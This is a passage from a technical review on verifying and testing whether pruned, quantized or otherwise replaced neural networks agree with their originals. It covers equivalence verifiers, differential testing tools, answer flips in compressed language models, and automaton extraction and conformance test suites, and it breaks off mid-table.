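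Also, once the old network is out of service, nobody knows how confident it would have been about a new input. ε-equivalence is more convenient because a lead of 2ε in either network's scores guarantees the same choice, so the new network's scores are enough.

### What VeryDiff could prove

The table compares VeryDiff with α,β-CROWN, a leading general-purpose verifier. Teuber and colleagues joined each pair of networks into one so that α,β-CROWN could check them. The ACAS Xu cases use the 45 collision-avoidance networks with 5% to 30% of their neurons removed. The digit cases use a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, 5% of which were removed, and cover small changes to 100 images.

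| | ACAS Xu, ε = 0.05 | Digits, ε = 1 | Jets, confidence-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 306 | 701 | 1,600 |
| Proved by VeryDiff | 150 | 352 | 77 |
| Proved by α,β-CROWN | 121 | 175 | 18 |
| Disagreements found by VeryDiff | 153 | 62 | 1,427 |
| Disagreements found by α,β-CROWN | 150 | 110 | Not compared |
| VeryDiff's median speedup | 15 times | 517 times | 325 times |

The speedups cover only cases that both tools solved, at most 18 for the jets. The speedup for digits is probably inflated, because the researchers' settings made α,β-CROWN spend 80% of its time refining bounds for individual neurons. They also ran both tools on a single processor thread, although α,β-CROWN is designed to use graphics processors. The number of proofs is therefore better evidence than the speedups. α,β-CROWN was better at finding disagreements between the digit networks, probably because it starts with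 a dedicated search for them.

Tracking the difference explains less of VeryDiff's advantage on jets than it appears to from the table. With tracking off, it still proved 73 cases, compared with 77 with tracking on and 18 for α,β-CROWN. Most of the gain must have come from other parts of the tool, such as how it cuts the box.

The cases that needed tracking were more useful, however. All seven had a δ between 0.9 and 0.9999, while the three that VeryDiff proved only without tracking had a δ of 0.9999999. In one example, a network with two layers of 20 neurons had lost 10% of its neurons and gone through one more pass of training. VeryDiff proved agreement at δ = 0.9 in 300 seconds with tracking, but without it had covered only 19% of the box after ten minutes.

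Tracking works best when the weights have changed little. Teuber and colleagues also pruned networks that sort grains of rice into two varieties from seven measurements. Tracking raised the number of proofs from 200 to 236 for networks that they pruned but did not retrain, but only from 339 to 347 for networks that they also retrained. Retraining restored the accuracy to 92% or 93% even after they had removed 90% of the neurons, but it also changed the weights. An engineer who plans to verify a pruned network may therefore want to prune less and retrain more briefly than accuracy alone would suggest. Tracking also helped less for networks with four hidden layers than for those with two, partly because errors can build up over more layers.

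None of the equivalence verifiers that the researchers considered treats rounding rigorously. That matters for the collider, where a network would run on custom chips, probably with coarser arithmetic than the proof assumes. The verifiers can also have bugs. Marabou, another general-purpose tool, reported 13 false disagreements in cases where all the other tools had proved equivalence. Anyone can expose a false disagreement by running both networks on the input where they supposedly differ, but a false proof is much harder to notice.

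### Other ways to compare two networks

VeryDiff requires the two networks to have the same number of layers, though it can pad a narrower layer with zeros to match the other network's. Several other methods allow the networks to have different structures.

MILPEquiv applies the mixed-integer encoding described for the predictive controller to both networks at once. It can also calculate how far an input can move before the networks may disagree. It has worked on two digit classifiers with 64-pixel images and 84 ReLUs in total, but it doesn't scale well. On the 306 ACAS Xu cases, it completed only 16 proofs.

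Teuber and colleagues' 2021 tool, NNEquiv, uses star sets, which are zonotopes with additional linear constraints on the e's. When a set reaches an unstable neuron, the exact version of the method splits it into one piece where the neuron's input is positive and one where it is negative, so the ReLU needs no approximation. After the pieces pass through the old network, the tool sends the matching parts of the input box through the new one and compares the outputs piece by piece, though the number of pieces can grow exponentially.

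Nearly identical networks are especially hard for this method. Matching neurons cut the set in almost the same place, which doubles the work and leaves thin slivers that cause numerical errors. Differential verification works best when weight differences are small, and the 2021 paper recommends using ReluDiff and NeuroDiff for networks with rounded weights. NNEquiv beat MILPEquiv on four of five ε-equivalence benchmarks, but it proved only 37 of the ACAS Xu cases.

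In *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks*, Xiang and Shao (2022) merge the two networks into one, as Habeeb and colleagues did with two controllers, but give both halves the same input. If one network has fewer layers, extra layers pass its values along, and a final layer subtracts one output from the other. The drawback is that a general-purpose verifier has no information about which neurons correspond, and the errors from the two halves accumulate as in the separate calculation above. α,β-CROWN also had to work on a merged network in the comparison with VeryDiff.

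Habeeb and colleagues used their bound to extend an old controller's safety proof to its replacement. Xiang and Shao work in the opposite direction, analyzing the small compressed network and extending the result to the large original. This sped up the verification of ACAS Xu networks, but the method saves work only if bounding the difference between the two networks is easier than analyzing the large one directly.

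Some replacements only quantize the original network, which means lowering the precision of its weights and calculations, for example from 32-bit numbers to small integers. QEBVerif, a tool from 2023, is sound and complete for such networks. Teuber and colleagues did not include it in their tests because it doesn't apply directly to pruned networks. A network for the collider might well be both pruned and quantized, so an engineer might have to bound the effect of each change separately and add the bounds.

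### Robustness is a different claim

Two papers from 2026 apply similar methods to larger networks, but they prove robustness rather than equivalence. They compare one network's outputs on two slightly different inputs, not two networks' outputs on the same input. Robustness alone doesn't make a network a good replacement, because a network that always returned the same class would be perfectly robust.

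*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) presents TwoSafe, a tool built on VeryDiff's code. The two inputs can now differ, so the calculation can no longer start from a difference of zero. The method describes the inputs with a shared part and a small independent part for each, which lets them differ by at most the permitted amount. For a jet classifier with two layers of 40 neurons, TwoSafe proved in 0.7 seconds that changing each input by up to 0.001 never changes the class if the network's confidence is above 0.9. With a confidence threshold of 0.8, it found no answer in two hours.

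The difficulty depended on more than size. A network with 500 ReLUs and 561 inputs, which recognizes human activities from motion sensors, took 1.4 seconds at 0.9, while an ACAS Xu network with 300 ReLUs and five inputs took almost two hours at 0.7. The activity network was trained with a penalty that favors small weights, which Athavale and colleagues note helps with other verification problems. The penalty might also make a replacement easier to compare with its original, though they did not test that.

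Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, split the problem differently. Their tool, SABRE, picks a pair of matching neurons and considers separately the cases where the difference between them is positive and where it is negative. Like VeryDiff, it isn't complete. On ACAS Xu networks, SABRE solved 67 cases that a single pass without splitting had left open, compared with 12 and 9 for two methods that split individual neurons. On the largest network tested, which had 9,518 neurons, it solved 27 additional cases out of 156, mostly for very small regions around an image.

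The same cut could in principle be used to compare a pruned network with its original, since both problems track the difference between matching neurons, but it is less clear that it would help. On one image classifier, SABRE solved 5 cases when the two inputs could differ by 1/256 per pixel, while the methods that split individual neurons solved 16. When the permitted difference was three times as large, SABRE solved 8 and the others 4. Fukuda and colleagues conclude that their method works better when the differences inside the network are larger. In an equivalence problem, both networks receive the same input, so any difference comes from the weights and may be small after light pruning.

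### The distance to language models

These methods are very far from able to compare two language models. The largest network in VeryDiff's tests had three layers of 1,024 neurons and about 2.9 million weights, and its tests covered only small regions around individual images. A language model with 7 billion parameters, small by current standards, is about 2,400 times as large.

A language model's structure is also harder to analyze. VeryDiff handles weighted sums and ReLUs, but a language model multiplies quantities that all depend on the input and usually uses smooth activation functions. Each of these operations would need its own rule for bounding the difference, and the errors would build up over dozens of layers.

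Even with a fast enough verifier, it would be unclear what to prove about a language model. A box is a sensible set of inputs for 16 measurements of a jet, but a language model's inputs are sequences of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the points between two tokens' numerical codes don't correspond to any text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts, which is too many to run. Top-1 agreement between the original and a pruned model would almost certainly fail on some of them, because the original gives two next tokens nearly equal probability on some prompts. Once the two models choose different tokens, they continue from different texts, so a bound on their difference for identical inputs no longer applies.

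## Searching for inputs on which a compressed model disagrees

When two models are too large to compare by proof, a tester can still run both and look for inputs on which their outputs differ. The reference is often a full-size image classifier or language model whose owner wants a pruned, quantized or distilled copy that takes less compute to run on phones or smaller servers.

Ordinary test data reveal few differences between a model and its compressed copy. *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compares three image classifiers with their 8-bit copies. Tested on 10,000 images each, the copies chose a different class from their originals on 5, 9 and 62 images. But a search could take any image on which a model and its copy agreed and alter it until they disagreed, usually within seconds.

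### Differential testing of software

In *Differential Testing for Software* (1998), William McKeeman applied differential testing to compilers, which translate programs into instructions a computer can run. The tester generates a program at random, compiles it with several compilers and runs each compiled version. If one version prints 7 and another 8, at least one compiler has a bug, provided the language defines what the program should print.

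The tester never has to work out the right answer, which would be impractical for thousands of random programs. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) describes later uses of the method on PDF viewers, web security software and space flight software. The method cannot detect a mistake that all the versions share, and a compressed model often shares mistakes with its original.

### Following the gradient

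DeepXplore brought differential testing to neural networks. It needs access to the weights, because it uses the gradient, which measures how much an output would change if each pixel changed slightly. The search starts from an image x that every network places in the same class c. It picks one network, j, at random and tries to increase

Σ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁ · Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂ · fₙ(x)

where Fₖ(x)[c] is the probability that network k assigns to class c, and the sum runs over all the networks except j. The last term, fₙ(x), is the output of a neuron that no earlier test has activated. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of each part. The search then repeats four steps:

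1. Calculate the gradient of this expression with respect to the pixels.
2. Restrict the change to something plausible, such as making the whole image darker or adding small black patches that resemble dirt on a lens.
3. Alter the image slightly in that direction.
4. Run all the networks, and stop if network j now chooses a different class from the others.

The last term raises neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test input has activated. Pei and colleagues modeled it on code coverage, the share of a program's lines that its tests execute.

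The tests covered 15 networks, three for each of five tasks: recognizing digits, classifying photographs, steering a car, and detecting malware in PDF files and in Android apps. Starting from 2,000 inputs, the search found between 789 and 2,000 differences per network. In one case, darkening a picture of a road made a network steer right, into a guardrail, instead of left.

The three networks for each task had different designs, so they differed more than a model and its compressed copy usually do. Pei and colleagues also tried the search on nearly identical digit classifiers. When the classifiers' training sets differed in size by 10,000 images out of 60,000, the search took 257 steps on average to find a disagreement. It took 616 steps on average when the difference was 100 images, and found nothing in 1,000 steps when the difference was one image.

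### Searching near the decision boundary

*DiffChaser* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2019) is designed to find inputs on which two very similar models disagree, such as an original and its compressed version. Compression usually shifts the boundary between two classes only slightly, so the models disagree only in a thin strip around it, where the original gives the two classes almost equal scores. DiffChaser therefore searches for images whose top two class scores are nearly equal. It needs the model's scores but not its weights.

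DiffChaser starts with 1,000 noisy versions of one image, keeping every pixel within a set amount of the original. It ranks them by the gap between the two highest class scores, smallest gap first. It then mixes pixels from pairs of high-ranking images, changes a few more at random and ranks the results again. It repeats this until the two models disagree or time runs out.

The researchers compared DiffChaser with DeepXplore and with TensorFuzz, which favors inputs that put a network into a new internal state. They reduced some or all of the weights in three image classifiers from 32 bits to 16. The table shows how often each tool found a disagreement within two minutes, starting from 100 images per model.

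| Share of weights reduced | DiffChaser | DeepXplore | TensorFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82–95% | 0–6% | 0–5% |
| 50% | 100% | 3–7% | 0–35% |
| 100% | 100% | 1–21% | 0–40% |

DiffChaser also found disagreements when a model was converted to another format without compression. It found them for 4% to 18% of starting images after conversion to Google's TensorFlow Lite format for phones, with no reduction in precision, and for 85% to 100% after conversion to Apple's CoreML. Xie and colleagues suspect the cause is differences in how the platforms round numbers.

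An image on which one model is undecided may leave the other undecided in the same way, however. Tian and colleagues addressed this with DFLARE, which measures the difference between the models directly. It makes one random change at a time, such as blurring the image or adding noise, and keeps the new image if it scores at least as high as the best one so far. The score is

H(x) = |p(x) − q(x)| / 0.001 + O(x)

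where p(x) and q(x) are the two models' probabilities for the class they both choose. O(x) is 1 if the models' outputs are unlike any seen earlier in the search, and 0 otherwise. The search also favors types of change that have raised the score before.

In tests on 21 pairs of models, with 500 starting images per pair and a limit of three minutes per image, DFLARE found a disagreement every time, after an average of half a second and 25 runs of the two models. DiffChaser needed about 3,600 runs on average, and for three large photograph classifiers it succeeded from only 12% to 21% of the starting images. Rewarding new outputs accounted for most of DFLARE's advantage. Without this reward, O(x), its average success rate fell to 83%.

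### Realistic inputs and repairs

A disagreement matters less if the input could never occur. None of these three studies measured what share of its generated images a camera could plausibly produce. DeepXplore restricts the kinds of change it makes to an image, and DiffChaser limits the size of its changes. DFLARE keeps pixel values in the valid range but doesn't limit how far repeated changes can take an image from the original. Tian and colleagues argue that noise and blur are common in real photographs, but acknowledge that the generated images may not match what a deployed model receives.

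Later tools try to control how realistic the test images are. DRFuzz, introduced in *Regression Fuzzing for Deep Learning Systems* (2023), looks for negative flips between two versions of a model. It keeps its images realistic with a generative adversarial network, in which one network creates images and another learns to tell them from real ones. Its developers tested it on pruned models and on models that had been trained further or repaired. On average, it found nearly 13 times as many regression faults as DiffChaser (1,177% more). *DiffGAN* (2024) also uses a generative network to produce images on which two models of similar accuracy disagree, mainly to help developers choose between them.

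Repairing a model with the generated images can make it worse on ordinary ones. Tian and colleagues trained a small extra network to correct the compressed model's answers. On average, it fixed 33% of the generated disagreements but created new ones on 4% of the images where the models had agreed. For the 8-bit model that disagreed on 62 of 10,000 test images, it fixed 15% and created new disagreements on 0.52%. If it also fixed 15% of the ordinary disagreements, the disagreement rate on ordinary images would rise from 0.62% to about 1%. When they ran DFLARE again on six repaired models, it still found a disagreement from every starting image, though it needed 1.5 to 4.5 times as many runs.

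### When a search finds nothing

An unsuccessful search may only mean that the search was weak. For one digit classifier with 1% of its weights reduced, DeepXplore found no disagreements, while DiffChaser found them from 92% of the same starting images.

The time limit matters just as much. For one 8-bit image classifier, DFLARE found disagreements starting from 11% of images within five seconds, 44% within ten, 77% within fifteen and 100% within three minutes. A team that stopped after five seconds would have missed the disagreements near the other 89% of images.

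A test set with full neuron coverage can still miss an input on which two models choose differently, even if each neuron is active on thousands of its inputs. The full test set for PDF malware activated every neuron in Pei and colleagues' three networks, but DeepXplore started from 2,000 of those files and found between 789 and 1,253 new inputs on which the networks differed.

How long a search takes can still help a developer choose between compressed models. Tian and colleagues made 13 copies of a classifier, each with a different layer pruned. All 13 were within 0.1 percentage points of the original's accuracy, but DFLARE took much longer to find disagreements when the pruned layer was one of the last. In a separate test, the search succeeded faster as the researchers altered more weights. Search time therefore suggests which copy is closest to the original, but not how often that copy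 will disagree with it in use. A search can find a disagreement from every starting image even when the models disagree on only 5 of 10,000 ordinary images.

Bounding how often the two models disagree still requires a random sample, which can include altered images if the tester sets the probability of each alteration in advance. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under cryptographic assumptions, two models can differ on inputs that no efficient black-box test will find, so a better search will not always find the remaining disagreements.

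### Answers that flip while accuracy stays the same

Compressed language models disagree with their originals often enough that a tester can find disagreements without searching for them. Developers usually justify compression by showing that accuracy on standard tests has barely changed. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared individual answers instead, mostly for the Llama 2 and Yi chat models, which are now several generations old. Across six compression methods and seven tests, accuracy changed by at most about 2 percentage points, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped.

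They count a flip whenever an answer changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right, so only some of their flips are negative. They don't count changes from one wrong answer to another, which would raise the numbers by another 20% to 40% on multiple-choice tests.

Accuracy stays the same when as many answers change from right to wrong as from wrong to right. These changes can balance, even though some wrong answers change to other wrong answers, because wrong answers change more often than right ones. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, compressing the largest Llama 2 model to 4 bits changed 5% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

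Suppose the original model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right. Compression then turns 30 right answers wrong and changes about 53 of the wrong ones. If half of those become right, accuracy falls by about 0.4 percentage points, even though about 83 answers have changed.

Wrong answers change more often than right ones because the model's confidence in them is usually lower. The original model's top option led the second by an average of 0.76 in probability when the answer was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. A small disturbance can reverse only a small lead, which is also why DiffChaser searches for inputs whose top two scores are close.

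Storing weights in 8 bits while keeping the calculations in 16 bits caused almost no flips. At 4 bits, even the largest Llama 2 model had flips on 3% to 8% of answers. Harder tests generally produced more flips. On multi-step school mathematics problems, the rate was 12% to 30%, perhaps because one early change affects the rest of the solution.

How much users would notice is less certain. Dutta and colleagues had GPT-4 grade the models' replies in 80 short conversations out of ten. The largest Llama 2 model scored 7.43, and its six compressed versions scored between 6.80 and 7.23. But one compressed version of a smaller Llama 2 model scored 0.35 higher than its original, which the researchers attribute to grading noise. Most of the drops for the largest model were not much bigger than that, and all six were measured against the same original score, so noise in that score would affect them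 all. The researchers also read the replies themselves and found more mistakes and ignored instructions after compression, though they call that assessment subjective. They regard flips as a warning that behavior has changed, which may or may not cause visible harm.

### Newer measurements

Counting flips requires an answer key. Without one, a tester can measure how far the model's probabilities have moved. One measure is total variation, which for each question is half the sum of the absolute changes in the options' probabilities. If the probabilities for two options go from (0.7, 0.3) to (0.6, 0.4), the total variation is 0.1. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes work by Almeida Felicio, who found that the flip rate was close to the average total variation for 19 language models. The test covered 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies, according to *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026).

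A simple case shows why the share of changed answers might match the total variation. Suppose each question has two options, and the original model's probability for option A is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If compression lowers that probability by 0.05, the chosen answer changes only when the probability started between 0.50 and 0.55, which happens for 5% of questions. The total variation is also 0.05. Real probabilities are not spread so evenly, so a tester should check the match on a new model before relying on it.

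Restarting a model, running it on different software or processing more requests at once can flip answers even without compression. *Sirius-Tiamat* describes how Blagojevich and Sunderland count only flips beyond the number these changes cause. If restarts flip 1% of answers and the compressed model flips 3%, only about 2 percentage points are evidence that compression changed answers.

In 2024 tests by Dutta and colleagues, the 8-bit method SmoothQuant changed 16.9% of the smallest Llama 2 model's right answers on MMLU, while another 8-bit method changed 4.7%. They ran SmoothQuant on different software from the other methods, which may explain part of the gap.

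The code that runs the test can also change the results. In *One Verdict Is Not Enough*, Huo, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a video model could tell physically possible scenes from impossible ones. They ran each of 506 tests under four settings and grouped the tests by the number of settings under which the model passed. They kept the model's weights fixed while changing the code. Fixing a bug in their scoring code raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points but moved 11 tests to a different group. Changing how the code processed the videos raised accuracy by 2.6 points and moved 214 tests.

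### Changes that should not alter the answer

A compressed model can match its original on clean text but handle typing errors worse. *Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026) presents a tool that looks for such differences in text classifiers. It uses metamorphic testing, in which the tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the answer. Adding a space or a typing error to a film review should not change whether the classifier calls it positive, while adding "not" in the right place should reverse the answer.

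Alteron applies such changes to labeled examples once and saves the results as a fixed set of tests. For each new version of a classifier, it selects the examples that both the old and new versions get right when unaltered. It then compares how often each version responds correctly to the altered examples. If the new version's rate is lower by more than a set threshold, the tool flags a regression, and for the more serious types of change it blocks the release.

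Hossain and colleagues tested four versions of a BERT-type classifier, a fairly small kind of language model: the original, a retrained version, a smaller model distilled from the retrained one, and an 8-bit quantized copy of the distilled model. In 81 comparisons, Alteron flagged 16 regressions, 11 of them severe enough to block a release. Distillation caused the most regressions, and quantization caused only one. All 16 involved added spaces, changed capitals or typing errors, although at most 45 of the comparisons tested such changes.

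Retraining gave the clearest example of a problem that accuracy alone would miss. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy rose from 46% to 73% after retraining. But among the 7,513 examples that both versions got right, the share of answers that stayed the same when the tool added spaces fell from 69% to 45%.

The study was a small pilot with one family of classifiers and one sequence of updates, so it doesn't show how often distillation or quantization causes such problems in general. Like accuracy, Alteron's measure can hide flips. If the new version fails on 100 altered examples that the old one handled correctly, and succeeds on 100 others where the old one failed, the rate stays the same and the tool flags nothing. But the tool saves each version's individual predictions, so a team could count the flips directly.

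## A finite automaton replaced by a sequence model

A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time and remembers only which of a fixed number of states it is in. Suppose a string of 0s and 1s must never contain "000". Four states are enough to enforce this rule:

| State | String so far | Next state after 0 | Next state after 1 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Empty or ends in 1 | B | A | Accept |
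| B | Ends in one 0 | C | A | Accept |
| C | Ends in two 0s | D | A | Accept |
| D | Contains "000" | D | D | Reject |

Finite automata can describe the legal moves in a board game or the possible turns in a street network, and developers train sequence models on records of games and journeys. A sequence model predicts the next move or turn from all the earlier ones, so it does the automaton's job without containing the automaton.

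The reference automaton gives the correct answer for every string, but there are infinitely many strings to test. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (Vaandrager and Melse, 2024) points out that a faulty system can match the reference on strings up to the length of the longest test and differ on longer ones. Limiting the length makes an exhaustive check possible in principle. With a two-symbol alphabet, a tester can run all of the roughly 2.1 million strings of up to 20 symbols, but the 2.5 × 10^30 strings of up to 100 symbols are too many to run. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) notes that a verifier that can only run the model needs, in the worst case, about as many runs as there are inputs.

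### Equivalent histories

The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, defines a state purely by behavior. Two strings s and t are equivalent if, for every continuation x, the rule accepts sx exactly when it accepts tx. A finite automaton can implement the rule if and only if this equivalence divides all strings into finitely many groups, and the smallest such automaton has one state per group.

Under the "no 000" rule, "10" and "0110" are equivalent because both end in a single 0. "1" and "10" are not equivalent, because adding "00" to each gives "100", which is valid, and "1000", which is not. A tester who looked only one symbol ahead would miss this difference, since 0 and 1 can each follow either string.

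*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows how misleading a one-symbol check can be. In its example, a version of Connect-4, players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full, and the only illegal move is to choose a full column. If the board has 1,000 rows, a model that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal next move in more than 99% of positions.

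They derive two better tests from the theorem:

- **Compression.** The tester takes two histories that lead to the same state, generates 30 continuations from the model after one of them, and checks that the model also allows each continuation after the other. The model "allows" a continuation if it gives every symbol in it a probability above 1%. A single failure means that the pair fails.
- **Distinction.** The tester takes two histories that lead to different states and looks for the shortest continuations that are valid after only one of them. Recall is the share of these that the model also allows after only that one. Precision is the share of the model's own distinctions that are real.

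### Street maps, Othello and seating puzzles

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on turn-by-turn directions in Manhattan. The street network has 4,580 intersections, and a state is the current intersection and the destination, so there are about 21 million states. One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes under varying traffic, and a third from random routes. Nearly 100% of the turns the models predicted were legal.

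The researchers also tested two existing Othello models, one trained on championship games and one on synthetic games. The last column below shows how many routes or games stayed valid when each of the model's choices had a 10% chance of being swapped for another legal one. Without these swaps, at least 96% of each model's routes or games were valid.

| Training data | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid with detours |
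|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Shortest routes, varying traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random routes | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Championship Othello | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 5% |
| Synthetic Othello | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 97% |

Part of the championship model's 0.00 may come from the 1% threshold. A model that imitates strong players can give a foolish but legal move a probability below 1%, and the test then treats the move as forbidden. But the threshold can't explain the detour results, where the model produced illegal moves once the game reached unfamiliar positions.

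The compression test is also very strict. If the 30 continuations had 50 turns each, a model that misjudged one turn in 2,000 would fail about half the time. That may be why the model trained on random routes scored only 0.50 but handled detours well. But 20% of its routes were invalid when the researchers chose origins and destinations uniformly at random, which differs from the training distribution.

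Vafa and colleagues tested language models on puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution, but its compression score was only 0.21. This score is the share of pairs of equivalent clue sets for which the model judged five further statements the same way after either set. If those judgments were independent, 0.21 would correspond to about 73% agreement on each statement. A Qwen 1.5 model had the best score, 0.53. These models are now several generations old.

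Later researchers have adapted the idea. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) applies compression and distinction to the network's neurons by measuring how many active neurons two histories share, which needs access to the inside of the model. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) instead requires equivalent prompts to produce the same distribution of responses, because an open-ended task has no fixed list of valid continuations.

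### Learning an automaton from the model

These scores don't show what rule the model follows instead of the right one. To find out, a tester can learn an automaton from the model's answers and compare it with the reference. The standard algorithm is L*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987. It uses two kinds of query, which Angluin defines in *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988). In a membership query, the tester asks whether the model accepts a particular string. In an equivalence query, the tester asks whether a proposed automaton matches the model on every string and, if not, asks for a counterexample.

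Suppose the model has learned the "no 000" rule perfectly. L* starts with the empty string, "0" and "1", all of which the model accepts, so its first proposal is a one-state automaton that accepts everything. The counterexample might be "000". L* adds this string and its prefixes to a table. The model accepts both "0" and "00", so they look like the same state, but when another 0 is added to each, the model accepts "00" and rejects "000". L* therefore adds a column for the continuation "0" and then, for the same reason, one for "00".

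| String | Nothing added | "0" added | "00" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 0 | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| 00 | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| 000 | Reject | Reject | Reject |

The four different rows are the four states. To find where a symbol leads from a state, L* adds the symbol to the end of that state's string and looks up the row of the result. For example, "001" has the same row as the empty string, so a 1 leads from state C back to state A. The Myhill–Nerode theorem compares strings on every continuation, while L* compares them only on the finite set of continuations in the columns.

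The tester can easily compare the learned automaton with the reference by following both at once and checking every pair of states they can reach on the same string. If one state in a pair accepts and the other rejects, the automata disagree on any string that leads to that pair, and the tester can run the model on such a string to confirm the fault. If there is no such pair, the automata agree on all strings. Whether the model also agrees with the reference depends on how well the learned automaton describes the model.

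### Replacing the equivalence query with a sample

Anyone can answer a membership query by running the model once. Answering an equivalence query exactly is as hard as the original problem, so Angluin replaces it with random sampling. If the proposed automaton and the model agree on the whole sample, the algorithm stops. Otherwise it uses the disagreement as a counterexample. da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, use a sample of

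n = (1/ε) · (ln(1/δ) + i · ln 2)

strings for the i-th query. By the zero-failure calculation, a proposed automaton that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of strings passes with probability at most e^(−εn) = δ/2ⁱ. These probabilities add up to at most δ over all queries, however many there are. The final automaton is therefore "probably approximately correct": with probability at least 1 − δ, it disagrees with the model on at most a fraction ε of strings from the same distribution.

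For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the first query takes 369 strings and the tenth takes 993. The zero-failure bound requires only about 300 strings for a single automaton chosen in advance. A tester who only wants to bound the disagreement rate can therefore skip L* and compare the model with the reference directly.

The advantage of L* is that it can find and describe faults. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) reports finding misclassified inputs faster with L* than with random sampling alone. The networks were recurrent, meaning they update a fixed-size memory after each symbol. A loop in the learned automaton often revealed a family of errors. *On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks* describes learning an automaton for the faulty strings directly. If this automaton accepts any strings, the network certainly violates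 the requirement. If it accepts none, the method gives an upper bound on the probability of a violation.

The guarantee depends heavily on the distribution the test strings are drawn from. Only about one in 3,800 random strings of 100 symbols avoids "000", so a model that rejected every string would be wrong only on those. It would pass a comparison with the reference on 369 random strings of that length about 91% of the time.

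### Automata extracted from transformers

Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, trained BERT-type transformers on 16 sets of rules and extracted an automaton from each transformer. The transformers learned 11 of them at least fairly well. For the rule "no 000", the extracted automaton was exactly right. For binary numbers divisible by 3, the transformer did no better than guessing. The automaton extracted from it had about 30 states, although three are enough for the rule, and matched the transformer on only 69% of strings. A small automaton may not describe a model that has failed to learn a simple rule.

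*Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (Adriaensen and Maene, 2024) uses a method from *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017). The method answers equivalence queries by dividing the network's internal activity into regions and treating each region as a state, instead of sampling. Adriaensen and Maene trained small transformers on strings of 32 symbols and tested them on strings of 100. They recovered the correct automaton in all three runs for five of seven rules.

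In two of three runs on parity, the rule that a string must contain an odd number of 1s, the extracted automaton was exactly the right two-state automaton. But the three transformers averaged only 46% accuracy on the last ten positions of the long strings, because they were reliable only on strings shorter than those in training. A tester who compared only the extracted automaton with the reference would have approved a model that fails on long inputs.

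Adriaensen and Maene also trained transformers only on valid strings. These transformers never learned a "dead" state such as D, from which no continuation can make the string valid. For the rule that a string may contain only 1s, the extracted automata matched the transformers perfectly, but the transformers got all of the last ten positions wrong on the test set.

Sequence accuracy, a common measure, can hide this fault. At each step the model marks which symbols may come next, and it accepts a string if it marked every symbol in the string as valid and allows the string to end where it does. Once the model marks a symbol as invalid, the string is rejected, and later predictions don't affect the score. A model could reject the third 0 in "0001", then continue as if that 0 had not occurred, and still get a perfect score. Adriaensen and Maene show that an automaton for movement along a corridor,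 where walking into a wall has no effect, can score perfectly on a test of nested brackets, where one bracket too many makes the string permanently invalid. The mistake is harmless if the operator stops at the first invalid symbol, but not if the system continues.

Some extraction methods create a similar blind spot by not running the model on inputs it should reject, although these inputs are part of the operational domain of a system that checks inputs. An earlier method for learning bracket grammars rejected every badly nested string without running the model. Da Silva and Yovine used this method to extract a two-state automaton from a transformer trained on brackets. When they also ran the model on badly nested strings, it accepted some of them, and the automaton grew to as many as 53 states.

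Language models raise another difficulty because they assign probabilities to strings instead of accepting or rejecting them. Agarwal and colleagues propose approximating a one-layer transformer with a weighted automaton, which gives each string a number. Their method fills a table with a row for every string up to a chosen length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a maximum length of two, the table would already have 2.5 billion rows.

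### A finite test suite that proves equivalence

Under one assumption, a finite set of tests can prove that a model matches an automaton on every string. The W-method, which Vasilevskii and Chow developed independently in the 1970s, requires the tested system to have at most k more states than the reference. Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*, give the test suite as

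T = C · Σ^(≤k+1) · W

Each test joins a string from C, a string from Σ^(≤k+1) and a string from W. For each state of the reference, C contains a string that leads to it. Σ^(≤k+1) contains every string of up to k + 1 symbols, and W contains continuations that distinguish the states. For the "no 000" rule, C can consist of the empty string, "0", "00" and "000", and W can consist of the empty string, "0" and "00".

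If the model passes, the strings in C lead to as many different states in the model as the reference has, because the continuations in W distinguish them. The model has at most k other states, and each can be reached from one of these in at most k symbols. Adding one more symbol then tests every transition, and the continuations in W identify the state each transition leads to.

With k = 0, the suite for "no 000" has only 19 different strings. If a model has at most four states and passes all 19, it enforces the rule on strings of any length. In general the suite has 20 · 2ᵏ − 1 strings, so each extra state doubles it:

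| Maximum states in the model | Test strings |
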